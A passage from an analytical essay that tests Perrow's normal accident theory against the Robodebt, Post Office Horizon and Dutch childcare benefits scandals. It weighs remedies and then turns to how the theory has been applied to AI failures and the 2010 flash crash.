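The tax authority stopped benefits and reclaimed them in full without considering people's circumstances. Ministers kept information from Parliament, often by refusing to release documents on the grounds that they contained officials' "personal opinions on policy". For a long time they also gave MPs an incomplete account of how the tax authority used people's second nationality. Parliament passed a law that was "tough as nails" and then pressed for even harsher treatment of fraud. The courts failed to protect parents.

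Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. In its response to the committee, summarised by the trade site BTW Media, it blamed harsh rules, biased conduct by officials, the loss of a human approach and a failure to act on warnings.

The Council of State's part in the affair is unusual because one of its divisions advises the government on proposed laws and another is the highest administrative court. In 2004, the Council advised the government to include a hardship clause in the proposed general law on benefits. The clause would have let officials depart from the rules when the result was unreasonable, and the Council considered it crucial to preventing "grave injustices". Dutch social security laws generally include such a clause, but the government left it out of this one and Parliament accepted the omission.

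As a court, the Council then read the law as requiring full recovery. The law had no hardship clause, which gave this reading some support, since a judge could infer that Parliament had considered leniency and decided against it. But some legal scholars argue that the law always left room for proportionate decisions, and the Council eventually agreed with them. In two judgments on 23 October 2019, it ruled that the tax authority had discretion over how much to reclaim and had to avoid disproportionate consequences for parents, although Parliament had not changed the relevant law. In 2021, the Council acknowledged that it had long failed to give parents the protection they could expect from it.

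A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, looked at the wider campaign against fraud. Its members again criticised the Council of State, and also the press. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), they found that journalists had copied one another and created hype over the "Bulgarian fraud" of 2013, in which a Bulgarian criminal organisation defrauded the Dutch benefits system. The inquiry saw the uproar as one reason the tax authority and other bodies became more aggressive towards foreigners they suspected of fraud. It recommended wider access to legal aid, a budget of €100 million for the privacy regulator and more support for MPs in making laws and checking how officials apply them.

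### Victims and compensation

Early accounts put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the state secretary's replies to MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, including just over €1.7 billion for this basic compensation.

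The operation has had serious administrative problems of its own. An initial quick check failed to identify 14,805 parents whom officials recognised after a full assessment. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to reach a decision by a certain date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

Officials have finished nearly all the basic assessments, but many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. By March 2026 about 19,000 had applied for it and 3,300 had completed the process. The government aims to finish by the end of 2027. According to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, about 80 per cent of affected parents chose to go through a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which interviews each of them. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris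 grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the foundation was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675 to meet the deadline. An undated report from the Dutch news agency ANP, carried in Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, says the government is likely to miss the deadline.

The number of victims is also in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, whose seven sources claimed that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents were not victims. The government had compensated these parents because it believed the tax authority had stopped their benefits without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. The sources said that many had received such a letter, and that ministers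 had prevented staff from checking the records. The government's auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records existed and were accurate. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the story, but said nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file.

If NRC is right, the official total greatly overstates how many parents the tax authority treated unfairly in this way. But a parent whose letter gave her a chance to respond could still have received a disproportionate demand later. So the number of parents who suffered from the full-repayment rule itself is less certain than the official total suggests.

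### What was complex about it

Research on why people fail to receive benefits often treats forms and other obstacles as a deliberate way to discourage claims. *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Peeters and Widlak, 2023) uses the Dutch affair to examine the infrastructure of linked government data, through which errors can pass from one agency to another. An official who receives a record from elsewhere may not know how it was compiled or what it was intended to mean. If she acts on it, her decision becomes a record for the next official. Such links may be a source of what Perrow calls interactive complexity.

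Enbergs and colleagues show how something similar happened inside the tax authority. They used a safety engineering method for analysing how the parts of a system control one another, and found three mechanisms well known from industrial accidents.

The first involved the shared database of suspicions, where several divisions entered and updated records by their own standards. As a result, a caseworker could not tell who had registered a suspicion, changed it or acted on it. The monitoring list created a feedback loop. Officials checked people on the list more closely and so were more likely to conclude, sometimes wrongly, that they had committed fraud. Until 2019 the tax authority also used data from the list to train and test the models that flagged people for checking.

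The remaining mechanism was a misunderstanding of an on-screen box labelled "1x1". A tick meant that a case needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed and took it to mean proven fraud, so they refused the parent a personal payment plan. People trusted an indicator that meant less than they thought, as with the relief valve's lamp at Three Mile Island.

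These interactions are closer to Perrow's theory than anything in Robodebt, because each division could follow its own procedures and still contribute to a result nobody had planned. But they mostly determined whom the tax authority suspected and how hard it pursued them. If the debt collectors had understood the tick correctly, the mother in the example could have had a payment plan, but she would still have owed €9,600 over a missing €300.

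A similar loop connected the tax authority with the institutions that were supposed to control it. The tax authority demanded full repayment because the Council of State had ruled that the law required it. The Council of State deferred to Parliament, which had passed the law. Ministers did not give Parliament full information, and for years the Council of State gave it no sign that anything was wrong. Each institution could take the behaviour of the others as evidence that the rule was sound. The officials who made decisions and the judges who reviewed them relied on the same reading of the law. That reading was therefore a common-mode connection, and when it was wrong, both levels of protection failed together.

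This weakness helps explain why the affair lasted so long. It also gives some support to the idea that a system accident can happen across a whole field of organisations. But the connections were not hidden. The Ombudsman issued public reports, and lower courts openly disagreed with the Council of State. A few MPs kept asking questions, and their persistence helped expose the affair.

Van der Heijden and Kuipers (2026) argue in *Overlooking the obvious?* that an organisation's structure determines which information its staff notice. Officials accept formal goals, such as reducing fraud, without question. Specialised units see only their own part of a problem, warnings lose force as they move up the hierarchy, and people leave responsibility to whoever formally holds it. Senior officials can therefore fail to act without deciding not to. This explanation requires neither bad faith nor great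 technical complexity.

That plausibly explains how decent people let the harm continue, but it does not make the affair a normal accident. Van der Heijden and Kuipers study inaction that persisted despite repeated warnings and "clear possibilities for intervention". Those possibilities would not have existed in a tightly coupled system.

### A rule that people chose and defended

The law's drafters knowingly accepted its harshness. They expected parents to make mistakes in their estimates, and in the explanatory notes they made parents responsible for the financial risk. They also rejected the Council of State's advice to include a hardship clause.

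In *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state*, Fenger and Simonse (2024) trace the focus on fraud back to the 1990s. They see its culmination in the Fraud Act of 2014, which imposed heavy penalties even for administrative errors. After the Bulgarian fraud, the state secretary for finance warned MPs that a more rigid policy could hurt innocent people, but most of them asked for even stricter measures. The Council of State warned that the government's proposal would weaken people's legal protection and that Parliament was moving too fast to examine it properly. Both chambers passed the proposal unanimously within six months of the debate on the fraud.

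The interviewee in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) argues that the public itself had demanded zero tolerance and would do so again after the next fraud. The interviewee thinks the minister should have said in 2013 that mistakes sometimes cost a few million euros. The interviewee also says that administrative bodies had resisted the hard line from the outset, even at the highest level. This makes it harder to blame the affair on zealous officials alone.

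Warnings about the results also reached people in power. In 2013 the Ombudsman reported on how repayment demands affected vulnerable people, and in 2015 on the need to consider individual circumstances. His 2017 report described the severe hardship that followed when the tax authority stopped childcare benefit and reclaimed all of it. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority and now the state secretary in charge of compensation, had written in an internal memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

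Under the rule drawn from the 2008 crisis, a warning is stronger evidence if it described the harm closely and reached someone who could prevent it. The advice of 2004 predicted injustice but could not describe how the tax authority would later treat an incomplete contribution, so it is relatively weak evidence. The warnings of 2017 were specific, and they reached the organisation that was issuing the demands. Heeding them would have spared parents at least two years of full demands, though it would not have helped those who had already lost their homes or jobs.

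Officials may have understood the rule but sincerely believed they had no choice, because the Council of State had repeatedly confirmed this and a civil servant should not ignore the highest court. That is a serious defence of individual officials, but not of ministers or MPs, who could have changed the law. The tax authority also had more freedom than this defence implies. It chose which parents to investigate, whether to stop their advances before investigating and whom to accuse of gross negligence. The Council's rulings on repayment did not dictate any of those decisions.

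### The five questions for the tax authority

Some of what happened inside the tax authority was an unintended breakdown. Nobody meant debt collectors to treat a request for further assessment as proof of fraud. But most of the harm came from the authority's normal operation. The process that demanded repayment of a full year's benefit was working as its managers intended, and the authority went on paying and reclaiming benefits throughout.

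Several failures at the Dutch tax authority interacted. An unreliable suspicion could put someone on the monitoring list, which led to more checks, and the same person could then be denied a payment plan because debt collectors misread a tick. This is the clearest example in the three scandals of an interaction that involved both an agency's computer records and its staff. But the largest single cause was the strict rule, and anyone could have worked out its effect in advance with the arithmetic in the table above.

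Caseworkers and debt collectors often could not tell what a record meant. Their managers could have found out by following a few files from beginning to end, and by 2017 the Ombudsman and one of the organisation's own lawyers had explained to them what was going wrong. The managers still did not understand because they did not pay attention.

The tax authority had plenty of time. It could have waited to collect a debt while an objection was open, or kept paying the advance until it had finished its investigation. The strict rule did tighten the coupling in one respect, because it removed every outcome between full entitlement and none, so a small gap in the evidence led directly to a very large debt. The coupling was tighter still for the family, which had to pay the childminder every month, and a parent who lost childcare could also lose the income she needed to repay the debt. But those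 were consequences of a policy, and the tax authority could have softened several of them without anyone's permission.

Greater care would have prevented much of the harm. Staff could have checked the evidence before stopping payments, used consistent standards in the database and asked what a tick meant. But they could not have dropped the strict rule on their own without departing from the Council of State's reading of the law. The answer to the last question is therefore more favourable to the tax authority than to the state as a whole.

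### The five questions for the whole set of institutions

If the system includes ministers, Parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, the harm looks less like a breakdown. Parliament passed strict laws by ordinary procedures, the tax authority carried them out, and judges enforced them. The state secretary had warned MPs that innocent people could suffer, and most of them wanted to go further, though none voted to ruin thousands of innocent families. This comes close to what Perrow in 1981 called a "calculated risk" accident, except that the risk fell on people other than those who calculated it.

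The strongest argument for calling the affair a normal accident is how the institutions interacted. Parliament, the courts and the Ombudsman are partly meant to catch one another's mistakes, but the failures of Parliament and the courts reinforced each other. The Ombudsman noticed the problem but could only make recommendations. Still, deference between institutions is familiar. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, attributed the Dutch judges' strictness partly to a tradition of deferring to Parliament. A lawyer who knew that tradition could have predicted that judges would be slow to challenge a harsh law.

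Nobody had a complete view of the affair, and ministers made this worse by withholding information. Until journalists and a few MPs forced the facts into the open, most of Parliament could not have known how the tax authority selected people. But Parliament could understand the full-repayment rule without knowing this. The Council of State saw the rule's effects in one appeal after another, because its judges could see how much a parent had failed to prove and how much the tax authority wanted back.

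The institutions had a great deal of slack over many years. A minister could have proposed a hardship clause at any time, and Parliament could have insisted on one. In October 2019 the Council of State removed the legal basis for automatic full recovery with two judgments on the same day, and the benefits system did not collapse as a result. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the Council did not have to work out what to do, because the lower courts that ruled for parents had shown it the remedy years earlier.

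Even if everyone had tried hard to prevent harm, some parents would still have lost receipts, and some officials would have suspected the wrong people. Because the tax authority paid advances based on estimates, it would also have had to reclaim money from families who had already spent it. But a proportional rule would have kept the mother's debt at €240. Many of the people involved were trying hard to prevent fraud instead, and for years they accepted the ruin of innocent parents as a consequence.

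## Comparing the three cases, and whether the theory can be widened to fit them

| | Robodebt | Horizon | Dutch childcare benefits affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the harm an unintended breakdown? | No, averaging worked as designed | The bugs were, the prosecutions were not | Partly inside the tax authority, but the full-repayment rule worked as intended |
| Did several failures interact? | Slightly | Yes in two of the four bugs; the Post Office's own errors mostly followed a foreseeable order | Yes in how suspicions spread, but the strict rule did most of the harm by itself |
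| Were those in charge unable to understand it at the time? | Some of them in 2015, hardly anyone from 2017 | Fujitsu for a few bugs; some Post Office staff knew by 2010 | Caseworkers often; managers, ministers and judges could have understood |
| Was there no slack to stop it? | There was plenty | There was plenty | There was plenty |
| Would it have happened even if everyone had tried hard to prevent it? | Probably not | Some bugs would, the convictions would not | Some wrong demands would, the ruinous ones would not |

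None of the three was a normal accident in the full sense, and all of them clearly had too much slack to qualify. Horizon's software and the institutions in the Dutch affair come closest to fitting the theory, while no part of Robodebt comes close.

Finding the central mistake also took a different kind of person in each case. A lawyer could find the mistake in Robodebt by reading the statute, whereas finding the one in Horizon usually took an engineer with access to the fault records. In the Dutch affair, somebody had to judge that a result the courts called lawful was unjust. The Council of State was well placed to do this. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), the second parliamentary inquiry found that the Council had approved the all-or-nothing approach for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences".

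Automation made the biggest difference to the number of people harmed. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) reports that Robodebt unlawfully raised debts against 433,000 people, and most of the scheme's operation took place within four years. The Post Office prosecutions reached only about 1,000 people in some fifteen years, because every case needed an investigator, a lawyer and a court. Any of these could have stopped a prosecution, whereas a Robodebt notice could go out without anyone looking at the file.

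### Speed is not the same as coupling

The harm in all three cases lasted for years, and The Jolly Contrarian treats Horizon's "glacial slowness" as a sign that the system was loosely coupled. Similarly, a reviewer of *Normal Accidents* describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has begun. On that reading, none of the three scandals was coupled tightly enough to be a normal accident.

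But Perrow defines coupling by slack, and only one of the characteristics he lists in *Accidents, Normal*, the impossibility of delay, concerns time. Leveson and colleagues note that engineers likewise distinguish coupling in time from other kinds, such as coupling through control or shared data.

A system can be tightly coupled even if it is slow. A woman whose visa allows her to work for only one employer may keep the job for ten years, but if the firm closes, she can't take another job and has to leave the country. An online shop that takes hundreds of orders a minute is fast but loosely coupled, because it can refund any of them.

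The length of a scandal is therefore a poor measure of coupling, because a long scandal can be made up of many short emergencies. Horizon's fifteen years of prosecutions consisted of separate cases, each with its own deadlines. A subpostmaster had to make good a shortfall by the end of the accounting period, however long the Post Office had been making the same mistake with other people.

This suggests that the schemes were tightly coupled for each claimant and loosely coupled for those in charge, which is true for many of the people affected. The Dutch mother had to pay her childminder every month, and she could not apply to a different tax authority. She could go to court, but that seldom helped. NL Times reports that a review of all 16,753 childcare benefit cases between 2010 and 2019 found that judges sided with the parents 23.2 per cent of the time, and that the appeal court then usually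 ruled against them.

The coupling was tightest for people who had no documents, money or legal help, so it depended on the person as well as the scheme. Someone who had kept her old payslips could usually get a Robodebt debt removed, and a tribunal could cancel it if she appealed. A subpostmaster with savings could cover a shortfall and keep disputing it.

Even where it is true that victims had no way out, this does not make the system tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. He cares about tight coupling because it stops operators from containing a failure before it spreads. A miner under a falling roof has no way out either, yet Perrow places mining towards the loosely coupled end of his chart. If a victim's lack of options were enough, almost every system that has a serious accident would count as tightly coupled, and the term would no longer distinguish reactors from other systems.

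The claimant's situation helps explain why the damage was so severe. A low-income household is a small system with little slack, where one fallback after another can fail, as in Perrow's story of the missed job interview. But an official who knew that a family had no savings could have predicted most of the consequences of a large repayment demand and prevented them by waiting.

### Redrawing the system boundary

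One way to widen the theory is to define the system more broadly. Horizon's software has some interactive complexity but did little damage by itself. A system that also includes the Post Office, Fujitsu and the courts covers the convictions and more interactions, such as a lawyer relying on an engineer who did not know how the lawyer would use his evidence.

Widening the boundary to include courts, ombudsmen and ministers also adds slack, because a court can adjourn a case, an ombudsman can investigate and a minister can suspend a scheme. A new cooling loop in a reactor adds interactions without adding anyone who can order a pause. The wider boundary therefore makes a scandal look more like a normal accident in how its failures interact, but less like one in how much slack the system had.

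The worry behind *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* is that an analyst can choose the system's boundary to suit the answer. A reasonable safeguard is to define the system, before looking for complexity, as every body whose decisions the harm depended on. For the Dutch repayment rule, that means the tax authority, the government, Parliament and the Council of State. Leaving out Parliament would make the tax authority look trapped by the rule, although Parliament could have freed it by amending one law.

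### Can an organisational field have a system accident?

Perrow himself suggested a bolder way to widen the theory. He took it from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who studied the contamination of an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York, by dioxins, which are highly toxic. As Perrow summarises the study in *Accidents, Normal*, the contamination was a simple component failure accident, but public and private organisations then fought over its cause, the size of the risk, who was responsible and who would control the clean-up. Perrow thought their interactions resembled interactive complexity and that their "sometimes tight coupling" produced a cascade of failures to deal with the contamination. He concluded that an organisational "field", the set of organisations concerned with the same matter, can have a system accident just as a single organisation can.

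This fits the three scandals better than a reactor comparison does, because it separates a simple initial fault from a complicated failure to correct it. Robodebt's income averaging, a bug in Horizon and a harsh Dutch benefits rule could each be the equivalent of the dioxins. The interesting question is then how tribunals, helplines, lawyers and ministers failed to deal with these faults.

The three cases differ in how tightly their organisations were connected. The clearest tight link was in the Netherlands, where a ruling by the highest administrative court left the tax authority little choice about how much to reclaim. In Britain, a conviction made the next subpostmaster's complaint less credible but did not oblige the Post Office to prosecute anyone. The link was looser still in Australia. When the tribunal ruled against averaging, a tighter link would have ended the scheme, but Human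 Services corrected one person's debt and carried on as before.

The organisations in Binghamton also obstructed one another, whereas those in the three scandals more often deferred to one another or stayed silent. Silence can be just as harmful, but it spreads differently because the people it affects can still act. A lawyer who hears nothing from an engineer can phone and ask, whereas people in the room next to a burst pipe can't keep the water out.

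Perrow also set a limit to his theory in the same article. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would misread the new date and that the errors would combine into a worldwide disaster. Organisations repaired many systems in advance, and the failures that did occur, in cash machines, power plants and traffic lights, stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the theory is appropriate for hard-wired "single systems", such as a nuclear plant or an aeroplane, which may be only loosely connected to one another. He contrasted a grid, in which a failure has one route to follow, with a web of overlapping relationships that offers many ways round a failure.

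The two remarks are compatible if most fields are webs and a few sometimes behave like grids. The institutions around the three scandals were mostly webs. Subpostmasters sued as a group after years of individual defeats, a tribunal member in Australia published his criticism, and Dutch MPs worked with journalists. A hard-wired system would not have had these ways to challenge it, although they were slow and some worked only because particular people were very persistent.

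When Perrow later wrote about failures by government agencies, he also relied on different ideas instead of extending normal accident theory. Understanding Society's *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* reviews his explanations of why American agencies failed to protect people from hurricanes and nuclear accidents. Complexity and coupling are only incidental to these explanations. He mainly blames interests, influence and power, such as when an industry captures its regulator or politicians appoint incompetent managers. However, these agencies were supposed to guard against disasters, whereas the ones in the three scandals caused the harm themselves.

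Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that adding interest groups, power and the basic insights of organisational sociology replaces the theory instead of expanding it. He is right about these cases, because the field reading fits them only if "coupling" can mean that judges deferred to Parliament and "complexity" can mean that officials did not talk to each other. With definitions that broad, the judges' deference and the officials' failure to communicate explain what happened, rather than coupling or complexity in the theory's original sense.

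### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Hopkins also objects that Perrow's concepts are so poorly defined that nobody can be sure which accidents the theory covers. Leveson and colleagues similarly point out that the only difference between Perrow's two kinds of accident is whether someone could have anticipated the sequence of failures. They also doubt that his two properties are independent, since in engineering the way parts depend on each other makes their interactions complex.

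This vagueness lets an analyst find feedback loops and common-mode connections in almost any large agency after a scandal. Perrow noticed a similar problem in accident investigations. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, but nobody examines the plants where A and B were present and nothing happened. Many benefits agencies share records, and many courts defer to parliaments, without ruining thousands of families, so a study of three scandals can't show how much these features raise the risk.

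Leveson and colleagues also object to comparing industries with different hazards. A refinery is more dangerous than a teddy bear factory because of what it contains, regardless of how its parts are connected. Public agencies also differ in how much harm their errors can do. An error that might lead to a small fine in a library's records can send somebody to prison if it is in a prosecutor's evidence. The severity of the Horizon scandal is therefore weak evidence of how complex Horizon was.

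Wolf and Berniker tried to answer such criticisms by measuring complexity and coupling within one industry. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow calls their 1999 study of petrochemical plants promising and says that it supports and even extends his theory. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) added another statistical test. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. He used the resources available to a refinery as a factor associated with coupling, and found a statistically significant relationship between those resources and the refinery's reliability (p = .01).

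This is a good reply to the charge that nobody can measure the concepts. It also avoids comparing refineries with toy factories, and it examines individual plants rather than assigning an entire industry to one spot on the chart. But a refinery with more money and staff can also maintain its valves better, so it should have fewer ordinary component failures. A link between resources and reliability therefore does not show that system accidents specifically become more likely when slack runs out. Leveson and colleagues would add that reliability is not the same as safety, since a plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours.

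Something similar might work for public agencies. Before the scandal, an auditor could have measured slack reasonably well by recording the roughly fifty-fold increase in the cases Human Services handled, the share of notices that a person checked, and the number of disputed debts on hold. Complexity would be harder to measure, because counting the records two agencies exchange doesn't show whether they understand them the same way.

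### What rival explanations add

Leveson and colleagues' most useful criticism for these cases is that an accident can happen without any part failing. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, crashed because its software treated normal signals from the landing legs as contact with the ground and shut down the engines. The legs, software and engines had all met their specifications. Similarly, under Robodebt an employer could report a year's wages accurately, the tax office could record them correctly and the program could divide them as instructed, and the debt could still be false. But the spacecraft's designers had overlooked the interaction, whereas government lawyers had warned about averaging before Robodebt began.

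Leveson and colleagues observe that, under Perrow's definition, hundreds of people could die without there being an accident, provided the system itself was not damaged. They prefer to define an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Under this definition, many of the false debts and convictions would count as accidents, though not necessarily as normal accidents.

Three other approaches explain parts of the scandals that Perrow's theory misses.

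- Disaster incubation, the sociologist Barry Turner's idea that misunderstandings and ignored warnings accumulate for years before a disaster, directs attention to the long period when nothing seems urgent.
- Normalisation of deviance, Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation gradually comes to accept departures from its own standards, explains how people can stop seeing a known defect as a reason to act.
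- Control-based safety analysis, which Leveson developed and Enbergs and colleagues applied to the Dutch tax authority, looks for missing or ineffective limits on what people and machines may do, and so can explain harm from a process that works exactly as specified.

An investigator can combine several perspectives on accidents. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, for example, compares six, including Perrow's. For the three scandals, control-based analysis is probably the most useful starting point, because it focuses on who was supposed to prevent the harm and what information they received. It doesn't require assuming that the systems were unusually complex.

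### Which remedies would have worked

The table shows how Perrow's main remedies apply to the three scandals, along with two other remedies that do not depend on his theory. Perrow also suggests making organisations pay for the accidents they cause.

| Remedy | Robodebt | Horizon | Dutch affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decouple | An officer checks each discrepancy before the department raises a debt: would have prevented most false debts | The Post Office freezes disputed sums and needs independent evidence before prosecuting: would have prevented most wrongful convictions | The tax authority waits for objections before collecting: would have helped families, but the full demand could still follow |
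| Simplify | No help, because the rule was already too simple | Fewer bugs, but not none | The state pays childcare providers directly: would have prevented many debts |
| Abandon | Ending averaging stopped the harm | Unnecessary if nobody treated Horizon's figures as proof of theft | Ending the strict rule was enough; the benefit could continue |
| Legal check | Independent legal advice before Cabinet decided | Access to fault records and an outside prosecutor | A hardship clause |
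| Duty to act on warnings | Appeal or stop after the first tribunal defeat | Tell branches about confirmed bugs and review past cases | Review the rule after the Ombudsman's reports |

Decoupling is the most useful of Perrow's remedies here. It would have helped in all three cases, even though those in charge already had plenty of slack, because it would have given some of that slack to the people facing a debt or a charge. If disputed sums were frozen, for instance, the Post Office would have to wait for the money, and the subpostmaster would not have to pay while the dispute was unresolved.

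Simplifying has more mixed results. Robodebt replaced a laborious search for each fortnight's wages with a single division, and the simpler method was wrong. But the Dutch scheme was awkward from the start because it paid advances to parents and checked the facts later. *Political overshooting in the Dutch polder*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the tax authority protested before the scheme began that checking claims in advance was almost impossible. If the state had paid its share directly to nurseries and childminders, the tax authority would have had no €9,600 to reclaim from a parent missing a receipt for €300. Errors in estimated income could still have led to smaller debts.

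Legal checks would have come earliest in Robodebt and the Dutch affair, before either scheme had harmed anyone. They are less dependable once a scheme is running. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, finds that the reforms made or planned since Robodebt protect individual rights better and may help against systemic harm, but do little about the structural causes. The value of a legal check also depends on the quality of the law it applies, as the Dutch rulings showed.

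People inside an organisation can also help. The Conversation's *Why are organisational cover-ups so common?* imagines the Post Office inviting subpostmasters to look for flaws when it introduced Horizon. High-reliability organisations take this approach. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* explains that their managers try to notice weak signals of trouble and treat near misses as lessons. Inviting subpostmasters to look for flaws would have been cheap and might have exposed the Callendar Square bug years before it was fixed. But once the scandals were well under way, the signals were no longer weak. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Post Office Horizon an accountability failure* (2024) remarks that there is little point in speaking up if those with the power to act do not listen.

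Boin and Kuipers (2024), in *Dramatisch beleidsfalen* ("Dramatic policy failure"), believe that a mechanism that makes somebody intervene is often missing. Their main example is Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands, where gas extraction caused earthquakes. After a strong earthquake in 2012, the mining regulator advised the minister to stop extraction as quickly and completely as possible. The minister commissioned fourteen studies, and extraction rose to 53 billion cubic metres, above the production plan's average of 42.5 billion. In 2015 the Council of State annulled his decision on production and imposed a limit of 27 billion. It took this binding judgment to make him cut production that far, despite the regulator's clear warning and all the research.

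A duty to act would work the same way. A department that lost a tribunal case about its method could have, say, 60 days to appeal or stop using the method for everyone. This is deliberately tight coupling, since the sequence is fixed and the department can't delay indefinitely. Perrow's advice to loosen connections is sound for the steps between an error and a person's bank account, but in all three scandals warnings were already too loosely connected to decisions.

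The duty would need a narrow trigger. Large agencies receive thousands of complaints, many of them mistaken, and an agency that had to stop for each one could not pay benefits. A tribunal ruling, a lawyer's written advice or a software fault that engineers have confirmed would be a better trigger. Even then, officials might avoid asking for advice they would have to follow, so an outside body such as an ombudsman would need the power to ask for it.

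### Whom the label protects

Perrow wrote of Three Mile Island that "the system caused the accident, not the operators". He had good reason to stress this, having observed that investigators usually blame the people at the bottom first, because an organisation can then retrain or replace them and change nothing else.

The three scandals are extreme examples of officials and managers blaming individuals for errors that came from software or rules. Those blamed were welfare recipients, subpostmasters and parents, and in Britain some subpostmasters went to prison. Perrow's theory is valuable here because it gives a reason to suspect the system before the person. A manager who had read him might have asked why so many apparently honest shopkeepers seemed to start stealing after they got a new computer system.

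But the same reasoning can excuse those at the top. Campaign4Change's *Most of the underlying causes of the Post Office IT scandal* (2022) says the causes are mostly unfixable and that dysfunction in Whitehall, the centre of British government, is no individual's fault. The interviewee in Erasmus Magazine describes the Dutch affair as an accident for which everyone is partly to blame, so nobody really is. Boin and Kuipers warn that if nobody establishes who could have intervened and when, officials can dismiss any administrative tragedy as a "problem of many hands". They find that Dutch policymakers chose to ignore or wave away clear signals.

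Others object to calling these accidents at all. The Dutch lawyer Ellen Pasman, quoted in the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*, writes that what went wrong "was no accident" and was a symptom of years of neglecting the rule of law. Green (2021), in *Computer says ‘guilty’*, considers it a scandal in itself that so many Post Office managers and lawyers knew of problems. An article in Prospect blames both individuals and a legal system that was no more robust than Horizon, which is more accurate than blaming only a few villains or treating the system as faultless.

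Perrow meant to move blame upwards, from operators to the designers, managers and elites who build risky systems. Using his label to excuse a minister does the opposite. In these three cases, the label would give a good deal of protection to the officials who had the power to stop the harm. It adds little for the people who were wrongly accused, because they can be defended without it. Calling Robodebt's income averaging a defective component is enough to clear the woman who received a false debt, and it leaves open who installed the component and who refused to remove it.

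## Fast and slow harms from AI under the same test

The software in the three scandals mostly followed fixed rules, and the harm built up over years. Since 2018, writers on AI have applied Perrow's theory to systems that learn from data, usually focusing on sudden failures. Other work describes slow harm, which is damage that builds up over months or years through many separate decisions. Perrow's theory can explain some sudden failures, but it fits slow harm badly.

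### How the theory reached AI

Maas argued in 2018 that even AI systems built for one narrow task are prone to normal accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises his reasons: the systems are complex and opaque, they interact at high speed, their designers have several objectives besides safety, and developers are racing each other. Opacity is close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity, and speed can leave no time to intervene, which is one form of tight coupling. Competing objectives and races are pressures on organisations, and Perrow's purest kind of system accident can happen without them.

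In the same year, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarised Perrow as saying that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any system with enough complexity and feedback loops. This summary leaves out tight coupling. Without that condition, Perrow would have had to count universities among his dangerous systems. Dietterich concluded that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation.

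Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, explain more specifically why AI should cause more normal accidents. Operators understand the whole system less as its AI components become more complex and do more. They give an example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began to use controllers that kept adjusting their own model of the machine. During a long calm period, such a controller received too little information, so its model drifted until the machine suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the missing information, the controller corrected its model, and the oscillation stopped. This happened only when the controller ran a real plant, so designers could not predict it, and an operator would have seen a fault appear and vanish for no apparent reason.

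Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight, so most AI failures seem to be unintended. But Perrow thought that most reactor accidents were ordinary component failures, and the same may be true of AI, so the count doesn't show how many of the incidents were normal accidents.

The remedies that follow from Maas's argument include making AI easier to explain, keeping it out of important functions and limiting its speed or autonomy. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a module that explains an AI system's faults is one more part that can fail, and that a wrong explanation can delay a diagnosis longer than no explanation. The operators at Three Mile Island would have been better off without the lamp that wrongly suggested a valve was closed.

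### A fast case: the crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulators of the share and futures markets, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. The crash centred on a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

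| Time (p.m., New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of them, start selling; the price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
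| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange stops trading in the contract for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

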